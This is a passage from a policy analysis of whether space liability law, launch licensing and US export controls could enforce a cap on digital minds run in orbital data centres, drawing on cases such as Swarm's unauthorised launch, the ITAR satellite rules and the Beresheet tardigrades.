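A launching State has a financial reason to check what it launches. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, it must pay for any damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, such as from a collision between two satellites, it pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. If there are several launching States, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

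Governments pass much of this risk to operators. New Zealand's Minister may require a permit holder to reimburse the state for international claims and to buy insurance. A satellite hosting 1,000 digital minds creates the same liability as an identical one processing weather data, so insurers have a reason to ask about fuel, batteries and the chance of collision, but not about whether the satellite's programs are suffering.

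The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. If a foreign satellite destroyed an orbital data centre, the owner's government could claim for lost property. The government might also claim for lost lives if the law came to treat digital minds as persons. But the convention does not cover what an owner does to minds on its own satellite, because that harm does not come from a collision or falling debris, and no other state would have a claim.

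Liability creates little incentive to be careful with a small fleet. Suppose each of an evader's ten satellites has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a casualty when it falls, the highest risk that the FCC accepts. If compensation were $10 million per casualty, the expected compensation for all ten satellites would be $10,000, compared with about $32 million to launch them. For a million satellites at the same risk, it would be about $1 billion, which might make a small country hesitate to license them. Liability therefore discourages large fleets more than small ones, whether or not the fleets are lawful.

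### Shopping for a licence

A private operator refused permission by its home state can look for a more lenient state, and several laws try to prevent this. New Zealand's citizens, permanent residents and companies need a permit to have a satellite launched abroad, and the Minister applies the same national-interest test as for a launch at home. Britain and France also require their nationals to get permission for launches from other countries. These rules apply to the person or company that arranges the launch, so an operator can often avoid them by setting up a company in a third country to buy both the satellite and the flight.

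Companies already answer to different regulators depending on where they launch. Rocket Lab's American arm launches from US sites without New Zealand's approval, according to RNZ (2024), while its flights from Māhia need permission from both countries. Shipowners have gone much further, registering ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, which have attracted large fleets by offering cheap and convenient registration. A state with no rockets could do the same for satellites by licensing the operators and registering their hardware, as long as some launching State accepted those licences and registrations.

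In January 2018, the American startup Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket, a few weeks after the FCC had rejected its application out of concern that they would be hard to track. IEEE Spectrum reports that Swarm had delivered the satellites to a launch broker in Seattle before the rejection, and that they then travelled to India and flew on a rocket operated by the commercial arm of India's space agency. The FCC found out only in March (In Compliance Magazine). Fortune (2018) calls Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator. Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty and accepted a five-year compliance plan, though Via Satellite (2019) quotes an FCC commissioner who doubted that the penalty was large enough to deter others. For ten data-centre satellites, the same penalty would add little more than 1% to the roughly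 $70 million cost of processors and launch. Nothing suggests that India knowingly ignored the FCC's refusal. The broker and the launch provider apparently relied on Swarm to have its American licence, so a state that relies on another country's licensing needs confirmation from that country's regulator.

Launching States could require such confirmation. Before each flight, the launch authority would ask the operator's home regulator whether it had approved the satellite, and would refuse to launch unless the regulator directly confirmed that it had. This would have stopped Swarm, but it would not stop an operator that had moved to a country with no cap, because that country's regulator could truthfully confirm its approval. To stop such an operator, the launching State would have to apply its own cap.

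### What a permissive state stands to gain

A state that lets others launch surplus minds earns very little if its only customer is the evader with ten satellites. At today's launch price, the first ten would bring in about $32 million, and replacements about $6 million a year. Russia, India or Japan would therefore lose almost nothing by joining a ban, and even a modest threat to their trade or their access to foreign satellite parts would outweigh the launch income.

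The calculation changes if digital minds do valuable work. Suppose each mind on a satellite earns its owner $10,000 a year. A thousand minds would earn $10 million in a year, more than the satellite's processors and launch cost (about $7 million), and they could keep earning for about five years. Many companies would then want to launch thousands of such satellites. A permissive state could charge them far more than the ordinary launch price because every other launcher had turned them away.

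A nearly complete ban is unstable because the customers each member state refuses go to the states that remain outside. The last permissive state with a suitable rocket therefore has the most to gain by staying out, and it can demand more to join than the first states received. Other governments could pay it to join or threaten it with penalties, but the payment or penalty would have to exceed the value of the business it would give up. They would do better to reach an agreement before an industry for launching these computers exists, while few states have customers to lose.

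A state willing to launch these computers might also be willing to host them on the ground. At today's launch prices, that would be cheaper than orbit, and the operator could replace failed chips. An operator with a willing host state would pay for orbit mainly out of fear that the government might later seize the machines. Failure to coordinate launch licences would therefore often be part of a larger failure to agree on a cap, which stricter launch rules would not solve.

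### An agreement between two states or among all of them

Together, the United States and China could control most large-scale launches. By McDowell's count, their satellites made up about 95% of the mass launched in 2026 up to late September. If they made a binding agreement, both countries' licensing authorities could cite it when refusing a payload.

Such an agreement would work well against an attempt to put billions of digital minds in orbit, because nobody else could launch that many soon. It would not stop an evader who needs only ten satellites like SpaceX's AI1. The satellites that all other countries launched in the same period weighed about 95 tonnes in total, as much as 24 to 45 AI1s. Russia would be the most obvious alternative launcher, but India, Japan or a European company might also launch them if its government had no cap.

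An agreement among all launching States would prevent operators from avoiding the controls by launching from another country, but it would be much harder to negotiate than one between the United States and China alone. About ten other governments would have to accept the same definition of a digital mind and the same method of counting copies. Some of them, such as Iran and Israel, have almost no relations with each other. Any of them could delay the agreement to win a concession on another issue. Countries developing their first rockets would also have to join before those rockets were ready, or the agreement would weaken as more countries became able to launch.

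The two powers could start with an agreement between themselves, then press other countries to join. They could, for example, refuse to launch a country's satellites unless it applied the same cap to its own rockets. This would matter to governments that depend on American launches, but less to Russia, which can reach orbit without either power. A bilateral agreement would at least reduce the number of states the two powers had to persuade or watch.

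### States that launch their own computers

A government that builds the computers, owns the rocket and launches from its own territory may not need a licence at all. It needs no permission from foreign regulators, and its domestic law may not apply either. New Zealand exempts its Defence Force from its space law unless Parliament or regulations provide otherwise, much as the FAA exempts US government payloads from review.

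Launch licensing can restrain the many governments that have no rockets of their own. New Zealand applies its ordinary tests to payloads owned by foreign governments, so it could refuse a ministry that wanted to launch digital minds from Māhia, just as it could refuse a company. The ministry could then approach another launching State or spend years developing a rocket. Licensing has the least effect on governments with the largest space programmes.

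A private group could also use this gap by finding a government willing to take ownership of the satellites. The government would launch them as a state mission and let the group run its minds on them, perhaps in return for a share of the work. Other countries could still punish the group's members and companies if they came within those countries' jurisdiction, but they could not block the launch by refusing a license, because no one would have applied to them for one.

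Only an obligation on the state itself covers a government's own launches. The United States and China would have to include military and other government satellites in any agreement, although they would least want anyone to inspect those. If they exempted these satellites, each could suspect the other of running millions of digital minds on military hardware, and each would have a reason to do the same.

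## Export controls on chips, satellites and rockets

Export controls apply before launch, when someone sends a chip, a satellite or rocket technology across a border. They are strongest against an American who wants to launch computers for digital minds from China or Russia. They barely restrict an American satellite on an American rocket, because US law does not count a launch as an export. They also do not stop buyers in many wealthy countries from getting advanced American AI chips without a licence, building them into a satellite and launching it from a country that has no instance cap.

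### Why a launch is not an export

Two departments run the main US export controls. The State Department licenses military items on the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses most other sensitive goods, including commercial satellites and AI chips. Neither department counts a launch as an export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists "launching a spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" among the activities that are not exports. The State Department's rule in the eCFR, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, has the same wording.

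The exemption goes back to the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. Two years earlier, the Texas company Space Services had needed an arms export licence to launch a small rocket from an island off the Texas coast. Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA’s Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020), a post on a space law blog, recounts that the House science committee reviewed the laws that launch companies then had to follow, including the Arms Export Control Act, and found "significant deficiencies". Under the statute, launching a payload does not make it an export. Congress would therefore have to change the law to bring launches under export control, because BIS could not do so by rewriting its own rules.

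Other steps in the same project can still be exports, such as shipping a satellite to a foreign launch site. Selling a satellite already in orbit may also be an export. Under the BIS rules, an American exports an ordinary commercial satellite, even if the hardware does not move, by transferring its ownership, control or registration to a person in, or a national of, a country in Country Group D:5. These are countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

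Selling the same satellite to a company in Panama would not be an export under that provision. An American company could launch a data centre from Florida and later sell it to an affiliate in a country with no cap, although the FCC would have to approve the transfer of any radio licence. BIS already has a stricter rule for spacecraft that service or assemble other spacecraft. Selling one of these to a buyer in any foreign country counts as an export. BIS could probably extend that rule to large orbital computers.

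### An American satellite on an American rocket

Export control adds nothing to the FAA's payload review when a company builds its satellites in Texas, launches them from Florida and retains ownership. SpaceX's Starmind fits this description. The company exports nothing, so BIS never reviews the processors, even though BIS has more experience with advanced chips than the FAA does.

Sending software to a satellite by radio is not a launch, but BIS's definition of an export includes a transmission out of the United States, so an upload to orbit might count as an export. It would need a licence only if the software were subject to a specific control. The obvious one was the control on the weights of advanced AI models, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that BIS's new chip rule of November 2026 removed it. An American operator could now probably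 send a digital mind to its own satellite without a BIS licence.

### An American satellite on a foreign rocket

An American company that ships its satellite to a foreign launch site exports it to that country. If the site is in an embargoed country, BIS reviews the application under the arms embargo policy and in practice refuses it. This already rules out most foreign rockets for an American evader. By BryceTech's count, China and Russia made 110 of the 132 orbital launches by non-American organisations in 2025, or about 83%.

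Shipping a satellite to a launch platform at sea does not avoid export controls. *Commerce and State Modernize US Space Related Export Controls* (2024), a legal summary, explains that BIS treats a shipment to a launch platform in international waters as an export to the country that owns, controls or uses the platform. Sending a satellite to a Chinese barge therefore counts as exporting it to China.

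In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed licence requirements for certain spacecraft and related items going to three close allies, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom (*Export Administration Regulations*, 2024). The change was part of a package of rules that Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024) describes as the first major update since 2014. None of the three countries has a rocket that could carry a large data-centre satellite, but an Australian company attempted an orbital launch in 2025. If one of them developed a medium-sized rocket and had no cap on orbital computing, BIS might have to restore the licence requirement.

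For launches from India, Japan or French Guiana, BIS has more discretion. Like the FAA's most useful powers, its powers rest on national security and foreign policy. Since 2020 BIS has also weighed human rights abuses when it reviews most licence applications, mainly out of concern about surveillance technology. The FAA has no similar precedent. A BIS official could argue that mistreating digital minds is a comparable abuse, but the policy is about humans, and an applicant would point that out.

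An American company that helps fit a satellite to a foreign rocket is providing a defence service, which needs the State Department's approval even if the satellite itself is on the Commerce list. An operator relying on such help would therefore have to deceive or persuade two departments, compared with one for the FAA's review of an ordinary domestic launch.

### A foreign satellite with American chips

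If a foreign company builds the satellite and launches it on a foreign rocket, American officials can control it only through the parts inside. The BIS rules cover American-origin goods wherever they are, and many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under them because the factory uses American software or equipment. As of August 2026, the provision for advanced AI chips applied to shipments anywhere in the world.

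A chip can be under US jurisdiction and still need no export licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a legal briefing, explains that until November 2026 exporters of advanced AI chips needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country wherever they operated. A new rule then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight also list new requirements for the United Arab Emirates. Luxembourg was not added, so a company there without a parent company in an embargoed country could probably buy the processors for ten large satellites without a US licence.

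The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. That rule would have required licences for these chips worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers. A government that wanted to keep American chips out of foreign satellites would need an equally broad rule. BIS has also loosened its policy towards China. Under its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

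A foreign product usually falls under US export rules only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. BIS sets no minimum for most controlled satellite parts going to an embargoed country, so one American component can prevent a European satellite from flying on a Chinese rocket, though it would not stop the satellite from flying on an Indian one.

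### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The part of the new chip rule most useful for an instance cap covers what happens to chips after export. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know covered chips are going to a data centre "anywhere in the world" that gives companies from embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance.

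That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Twelve million units equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits TechCrunch. A satellite like SpaceX's AI1 design would count as 4 million units at the 10¹⁸ four-bit operations a second assumed earlier. Three would reach the threshold, and they could host 3,000 minds if each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

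A regulator of digital minds could copy two features of this rule. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing its computers among many small sites. The rule also requires a foreign data centre to get a new authorisation if it starts serving restricted customers with chips it already has. The same requirement could apply to an operator that repurposed a satellite in orbit.

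The current rule probably misses many orbital data centres. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and sending chips from an American factory into orbit on an American rocket is none of these. The rule is more likely to cover chips sold to a foreign satellite builder, if a satellite counts as a data centre. Even then, the need for a licence depends on who the customers are, so a European operator that ran its own digital minds would not need one.

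The rule may not survive a court challenge either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate this. If a court decided that BIS needed that bill, a cap on minds enforced in the same way would need new legislation too.

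### Google's radiation test

Governments have long controlled exports of radiation-hardened electronics, which are designed to keep working in space or near a nuclear explosion. Google's test of its Trillium processor suggests that orbital data centres do not need hardened processors. If they did, a government could restrict a small specialist industry instead of the whole market for AI chips.

Radiation gradually damages a chip's circuits as the dose accumulates, and single particles can flip bits or crash the machine. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, put a Trillium chip and its host server in a beam of 67 MeV protons to imitate the radiation in the low orbit that Google plans to use. They estimated the dose in that orbit at about 150 rad a year behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of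 aluminium.

| Total dose | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 150 rad | One year in orbit behind shielding |
| 750 rad | Five years in orbit, the planned life of the satellite |
| 2,000 rad | First irregularities in the chip's high-bandwidth memory |
| 15,000 rad | Highest dose tested, with no permanent failure from accumulated damage |
| 500,000 rad | Tolerance at which a main entry on the Commerce list covers a hardened chip |

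An ordinary data-centre processor withstood about 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years, although its memory began to malfunction at less than three times the five-year dose. The main export control applies to chips that can withstand more than 600 times the five-year dose, which an evader has no reason to buy. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower than ordinary chips and several manufacturing generations behind them. The Starcloud-1 test satellite flew with an ordinary Nvidia H100.

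Shielding is cheap by comparison. A 10-millimetre aluminium sheet weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so launching a square metre costs about $40,000 at today's prices, and only the electronics need covering. Governments also could not plausibly restrict exports of aluminium sheet.

Bit flips are a more serious problem for digital minds than the total radiation dose. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found about one undetected output error for every 17 rad, or nearly nine a year for each chip. If a chip produces one answer a second, roughly one in 3 million answers would be wrong. They consider this probably acceptable for running AI models, where a wrong answer usually affects one user once. A digital mind that runs for years might carry an error forward in its memory. An operator could compare copies to find errors or restore a saved state to undo them, but one that did not care about the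 minds might accept the damage.

In its test, Google exposed only one chip to the highest dose and modelled only one kind of low orbit. Radiation is much stronger in the belts higher up, where hardened parts might be worth their cost. Some satellites also use hardened parts for other jobs, as Starlink does for certain control and signal-processing chips. Restricting those parts could delay an evader or make its satellites less reliable, but it would not stop the processors from working.

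### Rockets and the Missile Technology Control Regime

Controls on rockets affect how many countries can launch. The main agreement is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the seven leading Western economies founded in 1987 and which now has 35 members. Each member applies the regime's shared guidelines through its own export law. The guidelines are strictest for complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, which members should normally refuse to export. Almost any rocket that can put a useful satellite into orbit exceeds that limit, because space launchers and long-range missiles use much the same technology.

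Export controls can delay a country's development of rocket technology, as they did in India. In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and the technology to make them, from the Russian company Glavkosmos. The United States imposed sanctions on both organisations in 1992. Russia then supplied finished engines but withheld the technology, and India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014.

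That delay kept India from building a more powerful rocket for about two decades, but India could still launch satellites on its smaller PSLV rocket, which needs no such engine. The PSLV first reached orbit in 1994 and can lift about 3.8 tonnes to low orbit. That is enough to carry one AI1 satellite at SpaceX's claimed weight, so ten flights could use up the tolerance in the central case.

The Missile Technology Control Regime does not govern what a rocket carries. A country that sells a launch keeps its rocket, so it transfers no missile technology to the satellite's owner. China, Iran, Israel and North Korea are also not members, although China has said it follows some of the guidelines.

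The United States gets more influence when its own rockets fly from foreign soil. It first signs a technology safeguards agreement with the host country, mainly to keep foreigners away from American hardware. Its 2019 agreement with Brazil also bars launches from the Alcântara site for countries that are under UN sanctions or that either government designates as sponsors of terrorism. A similar clause could bar launches of computers that exceed a cap on digital minds, but only in countries that wanted American rockets enough to accept it.

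### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The best historical test of control through components began in February 1996, when a Chinese Long March rocket carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral, veered off course and exploded near the launch site. American-built satellites had flown on Long March rockets since 1990 with presidential approval. Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, helped investigate this and earlier failures. Critics in Congress said the engineers had taught China how to build more reliable missiles. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

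Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts back to the Munitions List from March 1999. The State Department then regulated communications satellites much like weapons. Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV* reproduces an older version of the list that covered "all technical data, without exception, for all launch support activities". This included the satellite's mass, so an American engineer needed approval to give that figure to a foreign launch company.

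The State Department also applied the see-through rule. If a foreign satellite contained one part from the Munitions List, the United States controlled the export of the whole satellite. At the time almost every Western communications satellite had American parts, so the department could keep European as well as American satellites off Chinese rockets.

The restrictions stopped the trade almost at once. In 1999 the Clinton administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite system to an Asian company with Chinese investors. Loral never received permission to send Chinasat 8 to China. The last American satellites to fly on a Long March rocket under the old arrangements were Iridium telephone satellites, in June 1999. China did not launch another foreign-built commercial satellite for almost six years.

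Loral eventually sold Chinasat 8 to another company, which launched it on a European rocket in 2008. This counted as a success because the restrictions were meant to keep satellites away from Chinese engineers. A similar launch would defeat an instance cap, since the computers would be running in orbit no matter who launched them.

### European satellites without American parts

The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose satellite business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a version of its communications satellite without parts from the Munitions List. It advertised the design as "ITAR-free", referring to the State Department's arms rules. The first, Apstar 6, flew on a Long March rocket in April 2005. At least five more followed by 2012, for customers in China, Indonesia and Europe.

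The satellites that Thales Alenia sold as ITAR-free turned out to contain controlled American electronics. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over export violations that included selling these parts. Thales Alenia said its supplier had told it the parts were not subject to ITAR, and it stopped selling the ITAR-free line. Thales Alenia was a large and experienced manufacturer that had spent years removing American parts from its product, and it still missed some. Meanwhile, China developed its own communications satellites and sold them, with a launch included, to Nigeria, Venezuela and Pakistan.

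American manufacturers blamed the rules for the loss of their lead. According to a widely repeated figure from their trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, the US share of commercial satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That period begins four years before the rules changed, so the figure doesn't separate their effect from earlier trends. Demand also collapsed when the telecommunications boom ended in 2000, and European competitors were improving anyway. Slow licensing and foreign customers' fear of American rules very likely lost the manufacturers some sales, but the 48-point drop doesn't measure how many.

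Congress relented at the end of 2012. It let the president take commercial satellites off the Munitions List but kept the ban on sending them to China. On 13 May 2014 the State Department revised its part of the list in the Federal Register (2014), and BIS took over the removed items through *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014). Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the change, put the number of specific parts involved in the hundreds of thousands in slides for the FAA. The see-through rule no longer applied to most of them. For China, BIS kept nearly the same effect by applying its rules to foreign-made products that contained any amount of American satellite parts.

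### What the Chinese launch ban suggests about chips

The ban has kept Western commercial satellites almost entirely off Chinese rockets for more than a quarter of a century. This is good evidence that a country whose parts are in nearly every satellite can close one route to orbit, even when other governments do not share its policy. However, customers could easily comply because they could use European, Russian or American rockets instead. A ban on hosting digital minds would leave them with no rocket they could lawfully use, so they would have a much stronger reason to get chips from elsewhere.

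The ban was also easy to check, because everyone could see which country had launched a satellite. A chip exporter, by contrast, would have to predict which customers might put processors in orbit and run digital minds on them, perhaps years after the sale.

Advanced AI chips should be harder to replace than the parts that Alcatel designed out, since few factories can make them. Component control should therefore work better against a private group than against a state that makes its own chips, as China does, even if those chips are worse. If Chinese processors did a third as much work for the same power, the fleet would need 30 satellites instead of ten, weighing 63 to 120 tonnes in total. That is less than half of what China's main launch company put into orbit in 2025.

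## Recognising a payload that will host digital minds

Even if every launching State agreed to refuse satellites that would host digital minds, officials would still have to know which satellites those were. The recognition premise holds that they can. A reviewer would have to answer three questions about each payload:

- Is this a computer above a certain power?
- Will it run a certain program?
- Is that program a mind?

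An inspector who examines a satellite before launch can assess its power fairly well, but can't determine which programs it will run, because the owner can upload software later. Scientists also have no agreed test for whether a program is a mind. A regulator would probably have to limit the hardware instead, which would restrict many lawful satellites and still miss some illegal ones.

### Measuring the computer

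Processors are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has published a guide to verifying AI treaties. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and look for tampering, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties. It says they could start almost immediately with existing technology. Satellites should be easier to inspect than data centres, since each one is small and has to pass through a factory and a launch site.

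The cooling system is a check on the chip count. Nearly all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiating it into space. Forethought estimates that advanced radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, though nobody has yet deployed them at data-centre scale. At that rate, a satellite like SpaceX's AI1 design, whose processors draw 120 kilowatts on average, would need about 330 to 710 kilograms of radiators. With radiators like those on the International Space Station, which shed about 13 watts per kilogram, it would need more than nine tonnes.

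An owner who declared a small relay station would struggle to explain large radiators. But a large communications satellite also needs them to cool its amplifiers, so the size of a satellite's radiators and solar panels shows only the maximum amount of computing it could do.

### Programs sent up after launch

If an inspector finds only image-processing software in a satellite's memory before launch, the operator could still upload a digital mind once the satellite is in orbit. On the earlier estimate, AI1 would have about 20 terabytes of fast memory. A link carrying one gigabit a second could replace all of it in about 44 hours, and a 100-gigabit laser link could do so in less than half an hour. On the slower link, a language model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take just over an hour to upload, and a 100-terabyte brain emulation would take about nine days. A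 satellite in low orbit passes over any one ground station for only minutes at a time, so a small operator would need longer unless it sent the data through another company's constellation.

A regulator could hardly forbid software uploads to satellites, because operators use them to fix faults and close security holes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, although they think five years of serious effort could change that. One of their schemes involves installing verification hardware in data centres, which on a satellite would have to happen before launch.

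Existing ideas for working out what chips are being used for mostly concern training. MIRI points out that a large training run stands out because it needs fast connections between groups of chips. A satellite running digital minds would not need those connections, and from outside it might look much like a satellite running an AI that answers customers' questions.

### Why nobody can test for a mind

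A reviewer who knew exactly which program a satellite would run still wouldn't know whether the program was a mind. The best-known checklist is *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues. They drew 14 indicators from several scientific theories of consciousness. Some come from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a central hub of limited capacity broadcasts it to the rest of the system. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

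The checklist is based on the assumption that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Supporters of integrated information theory reject that assumption and tie consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the hardware. They hold that an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect emulation of a brain. If they are right, no satellite full of ordinary processors could break a cap meant to prevent suffering, whatever software it ran. Whether a reviewer should examine the program or the chip therefore depends on which theory is correct.

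Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published tests of both theories on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of each. Asking the program is also unreliable, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain fluently without feeling any, and a developer could train a model that did feel pain to deny it.

A legislature could avoid the scientific dispute by defining a digital mind in law, for example as any brain emulation or any program with enough of the indicators. A broad definition could make ordinary commercial AI breach the cap, while a narrow one could leave out programs that suffer. A cap on computers on the ground would have the same problem, but officials could inspect those computers again once they had a better test.

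### What reviewers take on trust

Launch reviewers mostly rely on what applicants tell them. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* describes how the American payload review worked in 2019. The FAA started from a presumption of approval and assumed that payload owners gave accurate and complete information in good faith. Owners had to report later changes, and the launch company had to certify that its application was true. Anyone who knowingly and willfully hid an important fact could go to prison for up to five years.

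The essay uses a piece of tape to illustrate the duty to report changes. An engineer who adds tape inside a payload to control its temperature need not tell the FAA. If a scientist suggests putting biological material in the tape, the owner must report it, because the payload now has another purpose. By the same reasoning, an owner who decided before launch to run digital minds on a satellite declared for weather forecasting would have to report that decision, even if the hardware stayed the same.

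The FAA now requires applicants to disclose a complete manifest, but it is still the applicant's own declaration. The threat of prison also deters false statements about chips much better than false statements about minds, because an owner who sincerely believes that its programs feel nothing can declare that no digital minds will be on board without knowingly making a false statement. The form would need questions about facts the owner cannot honestly dispute, such as which models will run, how many copies there will be and who may load new ones.

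Those answers might not bind the owner after launch. In Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, the space lawyer Laura Montgomery quotes a 1997 House committee report stating that the FAA had no authority to regulate what payloads do in orbit. On her reading, the FAA may stop a launch because of the payload but may not tell the payload's operator what to do with it. If she is right, the FAA could not hold an owner to its answers if it answered truthfully and changed its plans a year later.

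### The tardigrades on Beresheet

The best-known case of an undeclared payload involves Beresheet, an Israeli lunar lander that took off from Florida on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019 and crashed on the Moon on 11 April. That August, Wired reported that the lander had carried tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years when dried out. They were reportedly inside the Lunar Library, a DVD-sized archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to store a backup of human civilisation in space.

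TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload* reports that mission officials had approved the library, and that the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, and another engineer decided to add tardigrades and human DNA a few weeks before delivering it. According to part 1 of The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades*, they allegedly put tardigrades in the archive's epoxy and in the tape that sealed it. Spivack said he told neither SpaceIL, the non-profit that ran the mission, nor Israel Aerospace Industries, which built the lander. The Verge's *Why Stowaway Creatures on the Moon Confound International Space Law* reports that a senior SpaceIL engineer also hinted on Twitter that the team had not known.

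The FAA probably did not know either. Montgomery obtained its decision on the payload through a freedom of information request and found no mention of tardigrades. SpaceIL had declared its hazardous materials and its plans to land, send back pictures and measure magnetism. The FAA issued the decision in July 2018, seven months before launch, so the library may not have contained any animals when the FAA approved it. The FAA had also planned to monitor SpaceIL's contamination controls before launch. It is unclear whether it did, but nobody appears to have found the tardigrades. The FAA told The Verge that it was looking into the matter, and no penalty seems to have followed.

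Spivack is the only source for nearly all of this. Contributors to The Space Review complained that his story kept changing and were not certain that any tardigrades had flown. Nobody can examine the wreck to check.

The tardigrades might well have received approval if the foundation had declared them. International guidelines do not forbid sending organisms to the Moon, and NASA's planetary protection officer told The Verge that a small quantity sealed in resin would probably do little harm there. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether inspectors looking for something forbidden would find it. The tiny sample of dried animals was also much easier to overlook than a two-tonne computer would be.

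Beresheet better shows how declarations reach a regulator. The foundation supplied SpaceIL, SpaceIL bought a place on the rocket, and SpaceX held the launch licence. If Spivack's account is true, everyone except the foundation could have honestly signed a false statement. An orbital data centre might involve as many parties. A customer could rent processors from a cloud company that leases the satellite from its owner, and the customer might be the only one who knew that its programs were digital minds.

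*The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades*, a series in The Space Review, blames a few individuals more than the rules and recommends a penalty aimed at people who behave this way. Part 3 nevertheless argues that the incident strengthens the case for international oversight, because it casts doubt on whether American rules do enough to prevent risky behaviour. Blaming individuals does little to reassure a government with an instance cap, because a few individuals with ten large satellites could exceed the cap.

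### The limit of 16 H100s

A regulator that can measure only the hardware could treat every sufficiently powerful computer as a possible host. It could borrow a threshold from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that would forbid anyone to keep AI chips with more combined power than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 15,840 units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

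Under the draft, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a task together. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they measure the total computing power of any chips that could train or run AI. This would suit a launch regulator, who could ignore what the owner said the chips were for.

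The treaty's limit of 16 H100s was chosen with training in mind. The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and 16 H100s at full speed would need two years to do that many. But the same cluster could start running digital minds immediately, and could host about 16 if each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. With newer chips and coarser 4-bit arithmetic, a cluster just under the limit could host about 63. Someone evading the limit would then need about 160 small satellites to host 10,000 minds, instead of ten satellites like AI1. The total mass need not be much greater, and many small satellites can share a rocket.

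The rule for combining chips into clusters also suits training better than it suits digital minds. A mind that fits on one satellite doesn't need to exchange data with other satellites, so the 160 satellites could remain unlinked and count as 160 separate clusters. A regulator enforcing a cap would have to add up everything that one owner controls. The draft does count servers in the same building together, which would presumably include small satellites waiting in one factory. This is an advantage of applying the limit before launch, while the satellites are still together.

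### Three satellites under the limit

The table applies the limit to three satellites. The Earth-observation satellite has one Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact processor suited to analysing images on board. The communications satellite is hypothetical and uses eight H100s to manage its traffic. The orbital data centre is AI1, for which the table uses the earlier 4-bit estimate.

| Satellite | H100-equivalents | Over the limit? | Minds at 10¹³ operations a second each | Minds at 10¹⁵ | Minds at 10¹⁷ |
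|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth observation | 0.07 | No | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Communications with onboard AI | 8 | Not by itself | 800 | 8 | 0 |
| Orbital data centre | 250 | Yes | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

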